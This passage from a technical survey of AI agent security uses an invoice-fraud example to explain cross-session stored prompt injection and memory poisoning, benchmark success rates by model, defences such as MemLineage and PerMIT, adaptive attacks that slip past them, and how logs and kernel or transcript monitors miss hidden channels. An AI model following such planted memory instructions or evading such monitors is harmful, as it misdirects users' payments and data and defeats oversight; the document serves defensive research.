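6. **Restore the monitor's action history and the labels on saved data.** This prevents an agent from splitting a forbidden combination over two sessions.
7. **Compare saved facts with their current sources.** This reveals Sunday's change of account before the user sees an outdated preview.
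8. **Reject approvals that have expired, that an agent has already used, or that don't match the exact action.** This prevents an old approval from authorising a different payment.
9. **Repeat the checks on revocation, facts and approval as part of each consequential action.** This catches changes that occur after the task has resumed.

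## Stored content that steers a later session, and how to keep its history

Saved state can be complete and up to date and still contain an attacker's instructions. Suppose the email in the invoice task also asks the reader to keep the new account on file for all future payments. On Friday the finance sub-agent saves this to its memory but makes no payment, so nothing looks wrong. A month later, a colleague who never saw the email asks for a payment to the same supplier. The sub-agent finds the saved account in its memory and sends the money to the thief.

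### An injection in four stages

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, a preprint, call this cross-session stored prompt injection and divide it into four stages:

1. **Injection.** Hostile text enters through something the agent normally reads, such as an inbox.
2. **Persistence.** The text, or something derived from it, outlives the session in a memory entry, file or database.
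3. **Incorporation.** A later session loads the stored content into the model's context.
4. **Activation.** The content changes the agent's answer or action in the attacker's favour.

The stored version may be a summary that shares few words with the original. The attacker doesn't have to know what the later user will ask, or still be present when they ask it. Xie and colleagues compare the attack to stored cross-site scripting, in which someone leaves malicious code on a website and it runs in each later visitor's browser.

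Ordinary prompt injection takes effect in the session that reads the hostile text. Injection is direct if the text comes from a user and indirect if it comes from a document or website, and either kind can be stored. Memory poisoning is named for what the attacker corrupts. It includes attacks such as AgentPoison, in which the attacker can write directly to the agent's memory. Xie and colleagues assume an attacker without that access, but they also count content stored outside the agent's memory, for example in the supplier register. A poisoned entry that no later session reads has reached only the second stage.

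### Where the attacks succeed and fail

Xie and colleagues built XSPI-Bench to measure each stage separately. It contains 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. The agent first received an adversarial request and could save something to a persistent store. The researchers then ended the session, deleted the conversation and gave the agent a harmless request in a new session that kept only the stored state. They tested five models and ran each case three times.

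If $N$ is the number of attempts, $N_W$ the number in which the agent saved the content, $N_I$ the number in which a later session then loaded it, and $N_A$ the number in which it had the intended effect, the attack success rate is

$$\frac{N_A}{N} = \frac{N_W}{N} \times \frac{N_I}{N_W} \times \frac{N_A}{N_I}$$

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro in online shopping, the three rates were 97.5%, 98.7% and 68.8%. Their product is $0.975 \times 0.987 \times 0.688 = 0.662$, so about two-thirds of the attacks on the model succeeded.

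| Model and domain | Saved | Loaded later, if saved | Took effect, if loaded | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, shopping | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |
| GLM-5.1, shopping | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shopping | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| Average of all models and domains | 77.4% | 86.3% | 64.6% | 41.9% |

The averages in the last row multiply to 43.2%, not 41.9%, because an average of products generally differs from the product of the averages. The rows above it are more useful for choosing a defence. GLM-5.1 refused to save most of the hostile content but acted on everything hostile that a later session loaded. Llama-3.1-8B saved nearly all the hostile content and then often ignored it. Their overall rates are fairly close, but a filter on what enters memory would help Llama much more than GLM.

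The success rate depended even more on the attacker's goal than on the model. Attempts to plant false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and only 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. Xie and colleagues suggest that an agent accepts a stored fact as background knowledge, while a planted preference has to override its existing criteria. A supplier's account number is a fact, so the invoice attack falls in the category with the highest success rate.

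The kind of storage also affected how often hostile content reached the model. It always did when the software loaded the store at the start of every session, but did so about half the time when the agent had to search the store, mostly because the agent often didn't search. Storing outsiders' material in a searchable store therefore lowers the risk, but an agent about to pay a supplier has good reason to search for that supplier.

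Four widely used injection filters detected only 0% to 14.8% of the hostile content in the first session, and 0.4% to 36.2% when it reappeared in the second. A sentence such as "the supplier's account is now 9032" looks like ordinary business information in either session.

### Scheduled wake-ups and reloaded memory

In XSPI-Bench, a person starts the second session. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, includes sessions that start when nobody is there. Its benchmark, CarryoverBench, has 101 attacks in 12 personal-assistant scenarios. Thirty attacks use scheduled tasks, 36 use long-term memory, and 35 are ordinary injections for comparison.

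The tested assistant, Nanobot, is open source and keeps two files between sessions. By default, a timer wakes the agent every 30 minutes to carry out the tasks in the first file. In one attack, the attacker emails a request to add a "weekly tracking" task to that file, and the agent then sends private data to the attacker at each wake-up. Nanobot copies the second file, its long-term memory, into the model's instructions and tells the model to apply saved preferences without asking for confirmation. Once the agent saves text from a stranger, Nanobot therefore treats that text as an instruction.

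After each attack, the researchers ran five new sessions. The percentages below are shares of all attacks of that type.

| Model | Scheduled task: saved | Ran in session 1 | Ran in session 5 | Memory: saved | Took effect in session 1 | Took effect in session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 30.6% | 36.1% |
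| GLM-5 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Most of the difference between models came from what they saved. Once a hostile task was in the schedule, every model usually carried it out, although the evidence for GPT-5.4 is a single attack, the only one of 30 that it saved. Xu and colleagues found no measurable decay over the five sessions, as expected when each session reads the same unchanged file. In the memory tests, the user also repeated the same relevant request in each session. They therefore treat the memory results as an upper limit, since most real requests would be unrelated to the planted entry.

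The study tested three defences that give the model more text: general advice to distrust saved state, explicit permission to edit it, and a marker labelling it as untrusted. All three worked mainly by making agents less likely to save the attack. With the marker, the share of attacks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved fell from 16.7% to 3.0%, but both of the attacks it still saved took effect later. Agents with permission to clean up their files never deleted or corrected a planted entry. The general advice backfired on Qwen3, where the success rate of memory attacks rose from 52.8% to 72.2%.

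The memory attacks succeeded less often against all four models tested when they were moved to another agent program, Hermes. For Qwen3, the success rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8%. Hermes has a scanner for suspicious memory entries, but it matched none of the 89 files that contained the attacks, so it does not explain the drop. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models' caution when they had a richer set of tools.

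### Completed work with the attacker's value in it

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, tests how often a stored instruction puts the attacker's choice into a job that the agent otherwise finishes normally. A user would probably notice if the instruction made the agent behave erratically instead. In one example, an expense record says the reimbursement should go to Northstar Travel, but an imported note tells the agent to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries. The researchers remove the note, and in a new session the user asks for a routine summary. The agent produces a complete summary naming Harbor Clearing as the recipient.

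MemHarmBench has 288 such cases. The researchers ran them three times on OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent had retained a hostile rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59.38% to 76.39% of later sessions. In 55.71% of these sessions, averaged over the four combinations, the agent used the attacker's value, completed the task and showed no odd behaviour such as looping. A company that monitors its agents for failed tasks and strange action sequences would miss more than half of these sessions.

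These rates come from conditions that favour the attacker. The first task explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the agent gets one follow-up request if it doesn't save the rule. The rates count only the runs in which the agent retained the rule, which were 432 to 528 of the 576 runs for each combination. Over all 576 runs, the attacks succeeded in 49% to 63%. GPT-5 judged the results, including its own.

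A separate experiment tested whether agents stop following a retained rule after doing ordinary work. After four unrelated sessions, Claude Code with GPT-5 followed the rule in 60% of cases, down from 70% with no sessions in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 62.5% to 50%. Some forgetting therefore occurs as the agent keeps working, but far too little to rely on.

The headline figures from the three benchmarks measure different things:

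| Benchmark | How the hostile content arrives | What the rate is a share of | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSPI-Bench | An adversarial request to the agent | All attempts | 41.9% on average |
| CarryoverBench, scheduled tasks | Material the agent reads for another task | All attacks, with success in any of five sessions | 3.3% to 83.3%, by model |
| CarryoverBench, memory | Material the agent reads for another task | All attacks, with success in any of five sessions | 8.3% to 52.8%, by model |
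| MemHarmBench, outside content | An imported convention that the agent is asked to adopt | Only cases in which the agent retained the rule | 59.4% to 76.4%, by combination |

CarryoverBench tests the situation closest to an unsolicited email, and its rates vary widely between models. Even the lowest rate matters for an assistant that reads hundreds of emails a week, because one saved task can keep running.

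### When the agent signs a summary of hostile text

If every author signs its memory entries, a later session can reject entries from unknown authors. This stops an outsider who writes to the store directly, but not the invoice attack, because the agent writes that entry itself.

On Friday the assistant reads the extracted records, then saves and signs a note that one supplier's account has changed. On Monday the signature is still valid, because the assistant wrote the note and nobody has altered it. But the signature doesn't show that the claim came from a stranger's email, so the claim now looks like the assistant's own observation. This resembles boundary laundering, but it happens between sessions instead of between agents.

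*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a preprint from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls this laundering. In the hardest case, the original text contains no instruction. The attacker plants suggestive wording, and the agent's successive summaries turn it into something that leads to a harmful action many sessions later. To catch this, a content filter would have to distinguish the resulting summary from an honest summary of the same material.

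The later session needs a record of where each entry came from. FIDES tracks labels on data, but according to Ouyang and Hou its labels last for only one run. NeuroTaint saves labels with memory entries but doesn't sign them, so anyone who could write to the store could change a label.

### Distrust that follows the derivation

Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, records each entry's author, a hash of its original source, its trust level, and a list of its parents, which are the earlier entries that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. The author signs all of this, so nobody can later change the trust level or remove a parent without the author's key.

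The parent links form a graph. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how strongly the parent influenced the new entry. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1. Another uses a second model to score the influence. A third estimates it from the first model's attention values, which requires access to that model's parameters. Ouyang and Hou leave tests of the third method to later work.

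MemLineage then calculates the new entry's trust level. The scale runs backwards: 0 means trusted, 1 derived from trusted material, 2 derived from untrusted material, and 3 external. For a new entry $c$ with parents $P_c$, the rule is

$$\mathrm{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \mathrm{trust}(p)$$

Here $w(p,c)$ is the weight of the link from parent $p$, and $\tau$ is a threshold the operator chooses. The bracket equals 1 if the weight is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The new entry therefore gets the worst level among its strongly linked parents.

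Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and Friday's note has two parents, the user's request (level 0, weight 0.9) and the extracted records (level 3, weight 0.5). Both weights are above the threshold, so the note gets level 3. If the scoring model had given the records a weight of 0.2, they would have been excluded and the note would have counted as fully trusted.

Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust persists through any number of summaries as long as every link in the chain is above the threshold. If an entry has level 2 or 3 and the next link is above the threshold, the next entry must also have at least level 2, and the same argument applies to each later one. The theorem does not establish how often a scoring method will recognise a real influence.

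Before a sensitive call, such as a payment, a gate outside the model checks the stored entries that influenced the call. It can refuse the call, ask the user, remove the untrusted entries and let the agent try again, or replace a suspect argument with a value from an authorised source. The operator decides which sources may supply each argument. For example, a payee might have to come from a trusted bill or the user's own request.

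On Monday the gate would trace the changed account number to an outside email. It could still let the agent read the note and answer questions about it, since only the payment is sensitive. If the gate had a trusted account number for the supplier, it could send the payment there instead. That is correct if the email is a fraud, but if the supplier really has changed banks, the money goes to the old account. For payments, asking the user seems safer than replacing the number automatically.

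### How a high threshold loses the label

A high threshold sounds strict, but it makes MemLineage ignore more links and so lose more labels. Ouyang and Hou illustrate this with a scoring model that becomes less certain at each summary. The weight of link $K$ is

$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$$

For the fifth link, this gives $0.9 \times 0.7^4 = 0.9 \times 0.2401 \approx 0.216$.

| Link | Weight | Above 0.10? | Above 0.30? | Above 0.50? |
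|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.630 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.441 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.309 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.216 | Yes | No | No |

With a threshold of 0.30, the summary stays untrusted through four links but becomes trusted at the fifth, so an operator who tested only one summary would have concluded that the threshold was safe.

For chains of up to five links, Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10. By the formula, any threshold below about 0.216 would work. Their recommendation is lower because 0.10 was the highest of the seven thresholds they tested that kept the label, and the next one up, 0.30, lost it.

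The weights came from a script. Nobody has measured whether a real scoring model loses confidence in this way, and such a model might score some links much lower. Giving every parent a weight of 1 avoids the problem for any threshold below 1, but it brings back label creep, in which one hostile email taints unrelated work.

### What the MemLineage tests cover

The main test used a scripted attacker and no live model. It ran three attacks against each of three setups: no defence, signatures alone, and MemLineage. Without a defence, all three attacks succeeded. Signatures alone stopped the attack in which an unregistered author wrote to memory, but not the two in which the hostile entry had a valid signature. MemLineage stopped all three attacks and allowed all the harmless uses of memory tested. Each result comes from one fixed sequence of events, so it shows that the mechanism works as designed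 but doesn't give a success rate for real attacks. The test also gave every parent a weight of 1, so it didn't check whether a model can score influence correctly.

In a small live test, an agent summarised an outside document in one session and recalled only the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10, while GPT-5.2 never attempted it. With MemLineage, no harmful action went ahead, but with so few trials, the true rate at which harmful actions get through could still be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4 mini.

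Ouyang and Hou also tested MemLineage on AgentDojo, pairing each of three banking tasks with each of two attacks. The attack succeeded in only one of the six pairs against the undefended agent, so they built a version designed to treat records in tool results as trusted instructions. Against that version, the attack succeeded in all six pairs without MemLineage and in none with it. The agent completed the user's task in two of the six pairs when MemLineage refused suspect calls, the same number as without a defence, and in four when it replaced suspect arguments instead.

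Six pairs are too few to estimate how well the defence works, and AgentDojo has no memory between sessions. The trusted bill details also came from the benchmark's correct answers. A company would need a source that reliably identifies genuine bills, which is the hard part of the invoice task.

Three adaptive attacks got past MemLineage's default settings. In the first, the agent wrote an entry without recording its untrusted parent. In the second, the untrusted parent had a weight below the threshold, while harmless parents had high weights. The third used a chain of five summaries. In each case, MemLineage found no strong link to untrusted material, so it counted the entry as trusted. Stricter settings blocked the attacks, but refusing every sensitive action based on an entry without parents also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had saved directly.

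### PerMIT: untrusted memory stays closed until somebody confirms a value

MemLineage lets the agent read untrusted memories and checks their ancestry before a sensitive action. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at Stony Brook University and AWS AI Labs, uses the same separation for memory that CaMeL uses within a task. It keeps the text of untrusted memories away from the agent, so it doesn't have to estimate their influence on the agent.

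PerMIT treats as trusted only what the user typed and exact values that somebody has confirmed. Everything else in memory reaches the main model as a handle, a reference whose content the model can't read. As in CaMeL, a quarantined model processes the untrusted text. It searches the memories and returns more handles. If it summarises a memory, the summary is also stored as untrusted, so an attacker can't make text trusted by having it summarised, however many times.

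When the main model tries to use a handle in a sensitive tool, a gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. On Monday it might show account 9032, Friday's email and the instruction to pay the approved invoices. The user, or a verifying model acting for the user, can accept or reject the value.

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties, and have checked the proofs for a single user with Lean. The first is that every argument to a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that somebody confirmed for that tool. The second concerns the agent's behaviour in general. Take two runs $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ with the same user input, the same starting view and the same random choices, but with different untrusted memories. If $\mathrm{DT}$ is everything the gate displayed and every decision made there, and $\mathrm{Beh}$ is everything the main model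 did, then

$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2)$$

So an untrusted memory can change what the agent does only by changing what appears at the gate or what somebody decides there.

The proofs depend on the software labelling sources correctly and displaying values faithfully. They also don't prevent a user from confirming the thief's account and so authorising it. A confirmation remains valid after the payment it was given for, because it is tied to an exact value and one tool, but not to a task, a purpose, a date or the other arguments in the call. After the user confirms account 9032 for one €8,400 payment, the agent may pay the same account a different amount next month without a new confirmation. To prevent this, an operator would need a separate approval tied to each payment, as in Muruaga's APC.

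The researchers tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted memory stays dormant until a later session. They used four models and placed the hostile content directly in untrusted memory. No attack succeeded when the model checked its own requests at the gate, or when either of two small Qwen models checked them. With a gate that accepted everything, between 0% and 10% of attacks succeeded, so the separation itself provided much of the protection. But nobody has yet tested attacks that adapt to the verifying model, which is an obvious target because it reads the hostile value in order to judge it.

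PerMIT preserved most of the benefit of memory. With self-checking, the four models averaged between 83% and 93% across seven memory abilities, though the loss in performance varied by model. GPT-5.4 scored 83%, while an undefended agent that searched its memories in the usual way scored 99%, but 20% of the attacks on it succeeded.

PerMIT can also share memories among users. Once enough people or agents have confirmed an entry for a tool, others can use the entry without checking it again. In a test with communities of up to 90 agents and a quorum of ten, none of 12 planted injections gained enough confirmations. In each community, though, a single family of models wrote, checked and reviewed the entries. Simulations by Jiang and colleagues show that the risk rises when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If ten copies of one model all accept a plausible account change, their agreement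 may provide little more assurance than a single copy's approval.

### Removing recall, or removing the tools

An operator could do something much simpler than either system, such as stopping the agent from recalling memories or taking away its sensitive tools once it has read an untrusted memory. Two published designs, Memory Sandbox and RTW-A, take roughly these approaches. Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with their own simple stand-ins for these designs, so the results apply to the two ideas and not to the published systems.

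| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless uses of memory that still worked | Sensitive tasks completed with trusted and untrusted material in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | Not tested |
| No sensitive tools after untrusted content | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 13 |
| MemLineage | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 9 of 13 |

Removing recall defeats the purpose of giving an agent memory. On Trojan Hippo, agents without memory were safe from every attack but scored only 4% to 18% on the same seven abilities. Removing sensitive tools only limits the agent when it needs one while untrusted content is in its context. The last column shows MemLineage using its rules about which sources may supply each argument. It completed tasks in which the right value came from a trusted source, and blocked the attacker's value in all 13 cases.

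For the invoice task, the second option is still attractive. An assistant that has read outside email can prepare the payment list, and the company can require a person to submit the payments. This takes a few minutes on Monday and doesn't depend on a model's estimate of influence. The person still has to check the changed account number, but MemLineage and PerMIT would require that too.

The case for removing tools is strongest when the agent runs on a schedule, because nobody is there to answer an approval request. The CarryoverBench results also suggest that a hostile task will run almost every time once the agent has saved it. Xu and colleagues recommend restricting what such sessions can do, limiting where they can send data, and quarantining new entries before they reach persistent files, although they tested none of these measures. A company could let the overnight session read the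 inbox and draft replies, but hold outgoing messages and payments until somebody is at work.

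## What records can and cannot establish about an agent's behaviour

Suppose a supplier calls to ask why nobody has paid its invoice, and the company discovers that the money went to account 9032. An auditor who opens the records of the invoice task might try to establish five things, each of which requires evidence beyond what the previous ones required.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
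| The record is unaltered | Nobody has edited the log since Monday | A hash or signature that a forger can't replace |
| The record is complete | The log contains every payment | A recorder on every route by which an agent can act, or a second record to compare |
| The action happened | The bank moved €8,400 to account 9032 | Confirmation from the system where the effect occurred |
| An input influenced the action | The email led the sub-agent to use that account | A comparison with runs that lacked the email |
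| The agent had a particular aim | The sub-agent was trying to follow the email's instruction | Evidence of how it behaves in other situations, which may still leave several explanations |

### A hash chain with three entries

To make changes to a log detectable, software can link the entries in a hash chain. It calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

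Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The function below is far too weak for that, but its arithmetic fits on paper:

$$H(h, e) = (7h + e) \bmod 997$$

Suppose the chain starts from $h_0 = 1$ and the log holds the number of the email the sub-agent opened (17), the last digits of the account number it copied (9032), and the amount it paid. The first hash is $7 \times 1 + 17 = 24$. The second is 227, the remainder when $7 \times 24 + 9032 = 9200$ is divided by 997.

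| Entry | Value | Stored hash | Hash if somebody changes 9032 to 4417 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Email opened | 17 | 24 | 24 |
| 2. Account copied | 9032 | 227 | 597 |
| 3. Amount paid | 8400 | 19 | 615 |

If an accomplice in the finance department changes the second entry to the supplier's real account, 4417, the auditor recalculates the hash, gets 597 instead of the logged 227, and knows that someone has altered the log.

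The accomplice could delete the third entry instead. The two remaining hashes, 24 and 227, are still correct, and nothing in the file shows that a payment followed. The auditor can detect the deletion only if the company kept the latest hash, 19, somewhere the accomplice couldn't reach. With that copy, the auditor can also detect a more careful forger who changes the account and then replaces the later hashes with 597 and 615. The forged file is consistent, but it ends in 615 instead of 19.

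An outside copy covers only the entries that existed when the company made it. If the company sends out a hash every hour, somebody can still remove up to an hour of entries from the end. A chain also preserves mistakes. If the sub-agent's software recorded the wrong source for the account number, the hash of that false entry is still valid.

Few agent systems seem to have even this protection. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of traces that were tamper-evident or attested (certified by trusted hardware or another party). They chose the works they surveyed by following citations from 15 starting points, and nobody outside the team checked how they classified them. Some developers may also protect their logs without reporting it.

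### Effects that bypass the recorder

An intact log can still have gaps, because a recorder captures only what passes through it. Muruaga's APC closes some of these gaps by refusing any action that its own infrastructure hasn't recorded, but a script that opens its own network connection may never reach APC's monitor. An entry can also be incomplete, as when an agent evaded MemLineage by leaving an untrusted parent out of a memory record.

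One remedy is a second record kept by a different party. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, a preprint, apply this to bills for the use of language models. An agent's calls often go through a broker, which chooses a provider and later bills the user. A dishonest broker could charge for one call twice and omit another, and every receipt on the bill would still be genuine. In the proposed system, TokenProv, the broker and the provider both sign a record of each call that the provider accepts, and a party that holds such a record can send it directly to an auditor. If $N(c)$ is the number of receipts for call $c$, the auditor requires

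$$N(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the evidence shows that the provider accepted } c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule requires 1, but a duplicated receipt gives 2 and an omitted one gives 0. In the tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attack queries, even though they all had valid signatures. The audit is proven sound only relative to the evidence that reaches the auditor. If every holder of a signed record withholds it, the auditor has nothing to match against the bill. For the invoice task, the company could compare its agents' log with the bank statement, which the agents can't delete lines from.

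Two records of the same computer can also each supply information that the other lacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, a September 2026 preprint mainly from Amazon Web Services, King, Zhang and colleagues compared evidence from the application with evidence from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Application-level evidence consists of the tools available to the agent, the user's prompt and the agent's transcript. Kernel-level evidence consists of the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or a network connection.

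The researchers ran 4,047 sessions of an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, each in its own container, and recorded both kinds of evidence. The attacks included tampered tools, hostile files and web pages, poisoned memory files and malicious requests from the user. Ten detectors, ranging from decision trees to fine-tuned language models, then scored each session from one kind of evidence or from both. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are averages over the ten detectors for some of the 12 types of attack, all of which the detectors had met in training:

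| Attack | Application only | Kernel only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying data into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Poisoning the audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Planting a reference in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

A transcript is almost useless for detecting the secret copying of data, because it shows neither the reading of the credentials nor the copying. A record of system requests works better for that attack. Transcripts are more useful for detecting planted references, since this attack changes only text and the programs make much the same system requests as usual. The result for audit logs is uncertain because it includes only 11 malicious sessions.

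A harder test used a family of attacks that was missing from the detectors' training. Seven of the ten detectors did best with both kinds of evidence. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.750 with kernel evidence alone and 0.850 with both. But the highest score, 0.922, came from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B model that used only kernel evidence, so more evidence didn't always help. Falco, a widely used set of security rules for Linux servers, scored only 0.572.

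These scores don't measure how often an attack leaves no trace. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the recorded evidence showed the attack's effect, so an attack that escaped both recorders couldn't count against the detectors. They identify three kinds of attack that neither recorder reveals: changes to the content of a tool's result, signals hidden in the timing of calls, and information hidden in blank spaces. The invoice email resembles the first, because a payment to account 9032 makes the same system requests as a payment to 4417. They also assume that nobody interferes with the kernel recorder, although that recorder ran in the same container as the agent. Each detector examined one finished session of one agent at a time, so the study didn't test attacks spread over several agents or days.

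### From a log entry to an event

A log line that reads "pay €8,400 to 9032" may describe a payment that the sub-agent proposed, one that it requested, or one that the bank made. The payment service could have rejected the request, or the program could have crashed before sending it. A signed delegation record doesn't establish that the bank made the payment either, because it covers only what somebody authorised.

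Even a kernel log can show data being sent to an address it never reached. For safety, King and colleagues had a server in their laboratory intercept all outgoing traffic. When an agent sent stolen data to an attacker's address, the kernel log recorded a successful connection and the number of bytes sent, but the data never left the laboratory. The log accurately described what the operating system did, but an auditor would have been wrong to conclude from it that the attacker had received the data.

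The confirmation therefore has to come from where the effect occurs, which for a payment is the bank. The bank statement shows that the money moved, but it may not show which agent asked for the payment. King and colleagues reliably assigned system events to sessions. In a check of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events was in the wrong session's log. They did not solve the harder problem of assigning events to individual tool calls within a session.

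### Running the step again without the email

If the finance sub-agent had thirty emails in its context, FORGE's graph would link the payment to all thirty. To find which one was the source of 9032, an auditor can remove one email and rerun the step in a sandbox, which prevents a second payment. If 9032 disappears from the result, it came from that email.

This works well for a copied number, but less well for a decision, because a language model may decide differently each time. Suppose the email also claims that the finance department has already verified the new account. The sub-agent accepts the account in 70 of 100 reruns with that sentence and in 30 of 100 without it. The sentence clearly makes acceptance more likely, but the auditor wants to know whether the sub-agent would have accepted the account without it that Friday.

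To see how much the reruns can establish, imagine that the random choices in each run are fixed, so that each run has one outcome with the sentence and one without it. At most 30 of the 70 acceptances would have happened anyway. The sentence therefore made the difference in at least 40 of the 70, or 57%. But it may have made the difference in all 70, if the 30 acceptances without the sentence came from runs in which the sub-agent would have refused with it. So

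$$\frac{0.7 - 0.3}{0.7} \approx 57\% \;\le\; \Pr(\text{the sentence made the difference} \mid \text{accepted}) \;\le\; 100\%$$

More reruns would give better estimates of the 70% and the 30%, but they wouldn't narrow this range. Saving the model's random seed doesn't fully solve the problem, because removing a sentence changes the probabilities of all the words that follow, so the same seed may lead to an unrelated answer.

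Duplicated information causes a different problem. If two emails contain account 9032, removing just one changes nothing, so the auditor could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The auditor would also have to remove groups of emails, but thirty emails can form more than a billion groups.

### Why one run can't show noninterference

The company might want a broader assurance that no outsider's email can ever affect who gets paid. Computer scientists call this kind of property noninterference. As *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) explains, the classic definition requires that what one party observes is the same as it would have been without another party's actions. For the invoice task, that could mean

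$$\forall \rho_1, \rho_2:\; \mathrm{trusted}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{trusted}(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{payments}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{payments}(\rho_2)$$

Any two runs $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ with the same trusted input must lead to the same payments, whatever the outsiders wrote.

Nobody can tell from a single run whether an agent satisfies noninterference. Suppose a genuine supplier emails an invoice with account 4417, the supplier register also contains 4417, and the agent pays that account. One agent might always take the number from the register, while another copies whatever the email contains. Their action logs could be identical, although only the first agent satisfies noninterference. The difference appears only in a run where the two numbers differ, such as when the email contains 9032 and the register still contains 4417.

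Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term "hyperproperties" in 2008 for requirements that relate several runs. An ordinary property can be represented as a set of runs, so any single run either satisfies or violates it. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of runs, so it can be true or false only of the full set of runs that a system can produce.

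Two runs that differ only in the outsider's email but lead to different payments disprove noninterference for an ordinary program, but not for a language model, because its payments might have differed even with the same email. *HyperPCTL* (2018) describes a probabilistic version, in which a secret must not change the probability of anything an outsider can observe. For the invoice task, this would mean that the email's contents must not change the probability of any possible payment. An auditor can only estimate such probabilities. If 300 reruns with a hostile email all lead to the right payment, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still almost 1%, and that bound applies only to that email.

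### Evidence that supports a decision

An email can influence a payment without being good evidence for it. Wang and colleagues record a run as a graph of everything that happened, including what caused what, and derive a second graph from it to separate influence from support. The second graph keeps only links that show whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim, or whether one text derives from another. If content from a source reached a claim but nobody has established that it supports the claim, the link appears in the second graph as a "candidate".

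In the invoice task, the link from the email to the claim "the supplier's account is 9032" would be a candidate link, which a phone call to the supplier could turn into support or a contradiction. If somebody made that call on Monday morning but never told the user, the call would be good evidence about the account but would have no influence on the approval. Different runs can have the same support graph, so an auditor needs both the graph and a record of the run. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain of provenance.

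A monitor can look for support before an action takes place. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, a paper for the ASE software engineering conference in October, present a monitor called ProvenanceGuard. It looks for honest misunderstandings, which they call misalignment, and leaves out attacks and agents with harmful aims. Before an action that changes something, a language model makes up to three checks:

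1. **The tool must suit the task.** If the user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
2. **The details must come from somewhere.** If the user wrote $30, a request for $300 fails.
3. **The request must allow only one reasonable action.** If the user says "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so the monitor stops the agent and it can ask.

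For the second check, let $a$ be the details of the proposed action and $E$ the facts in the user's request and the earlier tool results. Each detail $p$ with value $v$ must derive from some fact $e$:

$$\forall (p, v) \in a\;\; \exists e \in E:\; \mathrm{DerivedFrom}(p, v, e)$$

Text that the agent is supposed to write itself, such as the body of an email, is exempt.

She et al. compared ProvenanceGuard with using a single prompt to ask a model whether an agent's action was misaligned. They averaged the results over 11 models.

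| Test | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, mostly vague requests (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, broader mix of errors (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs stopped (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful office tasks stopped (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

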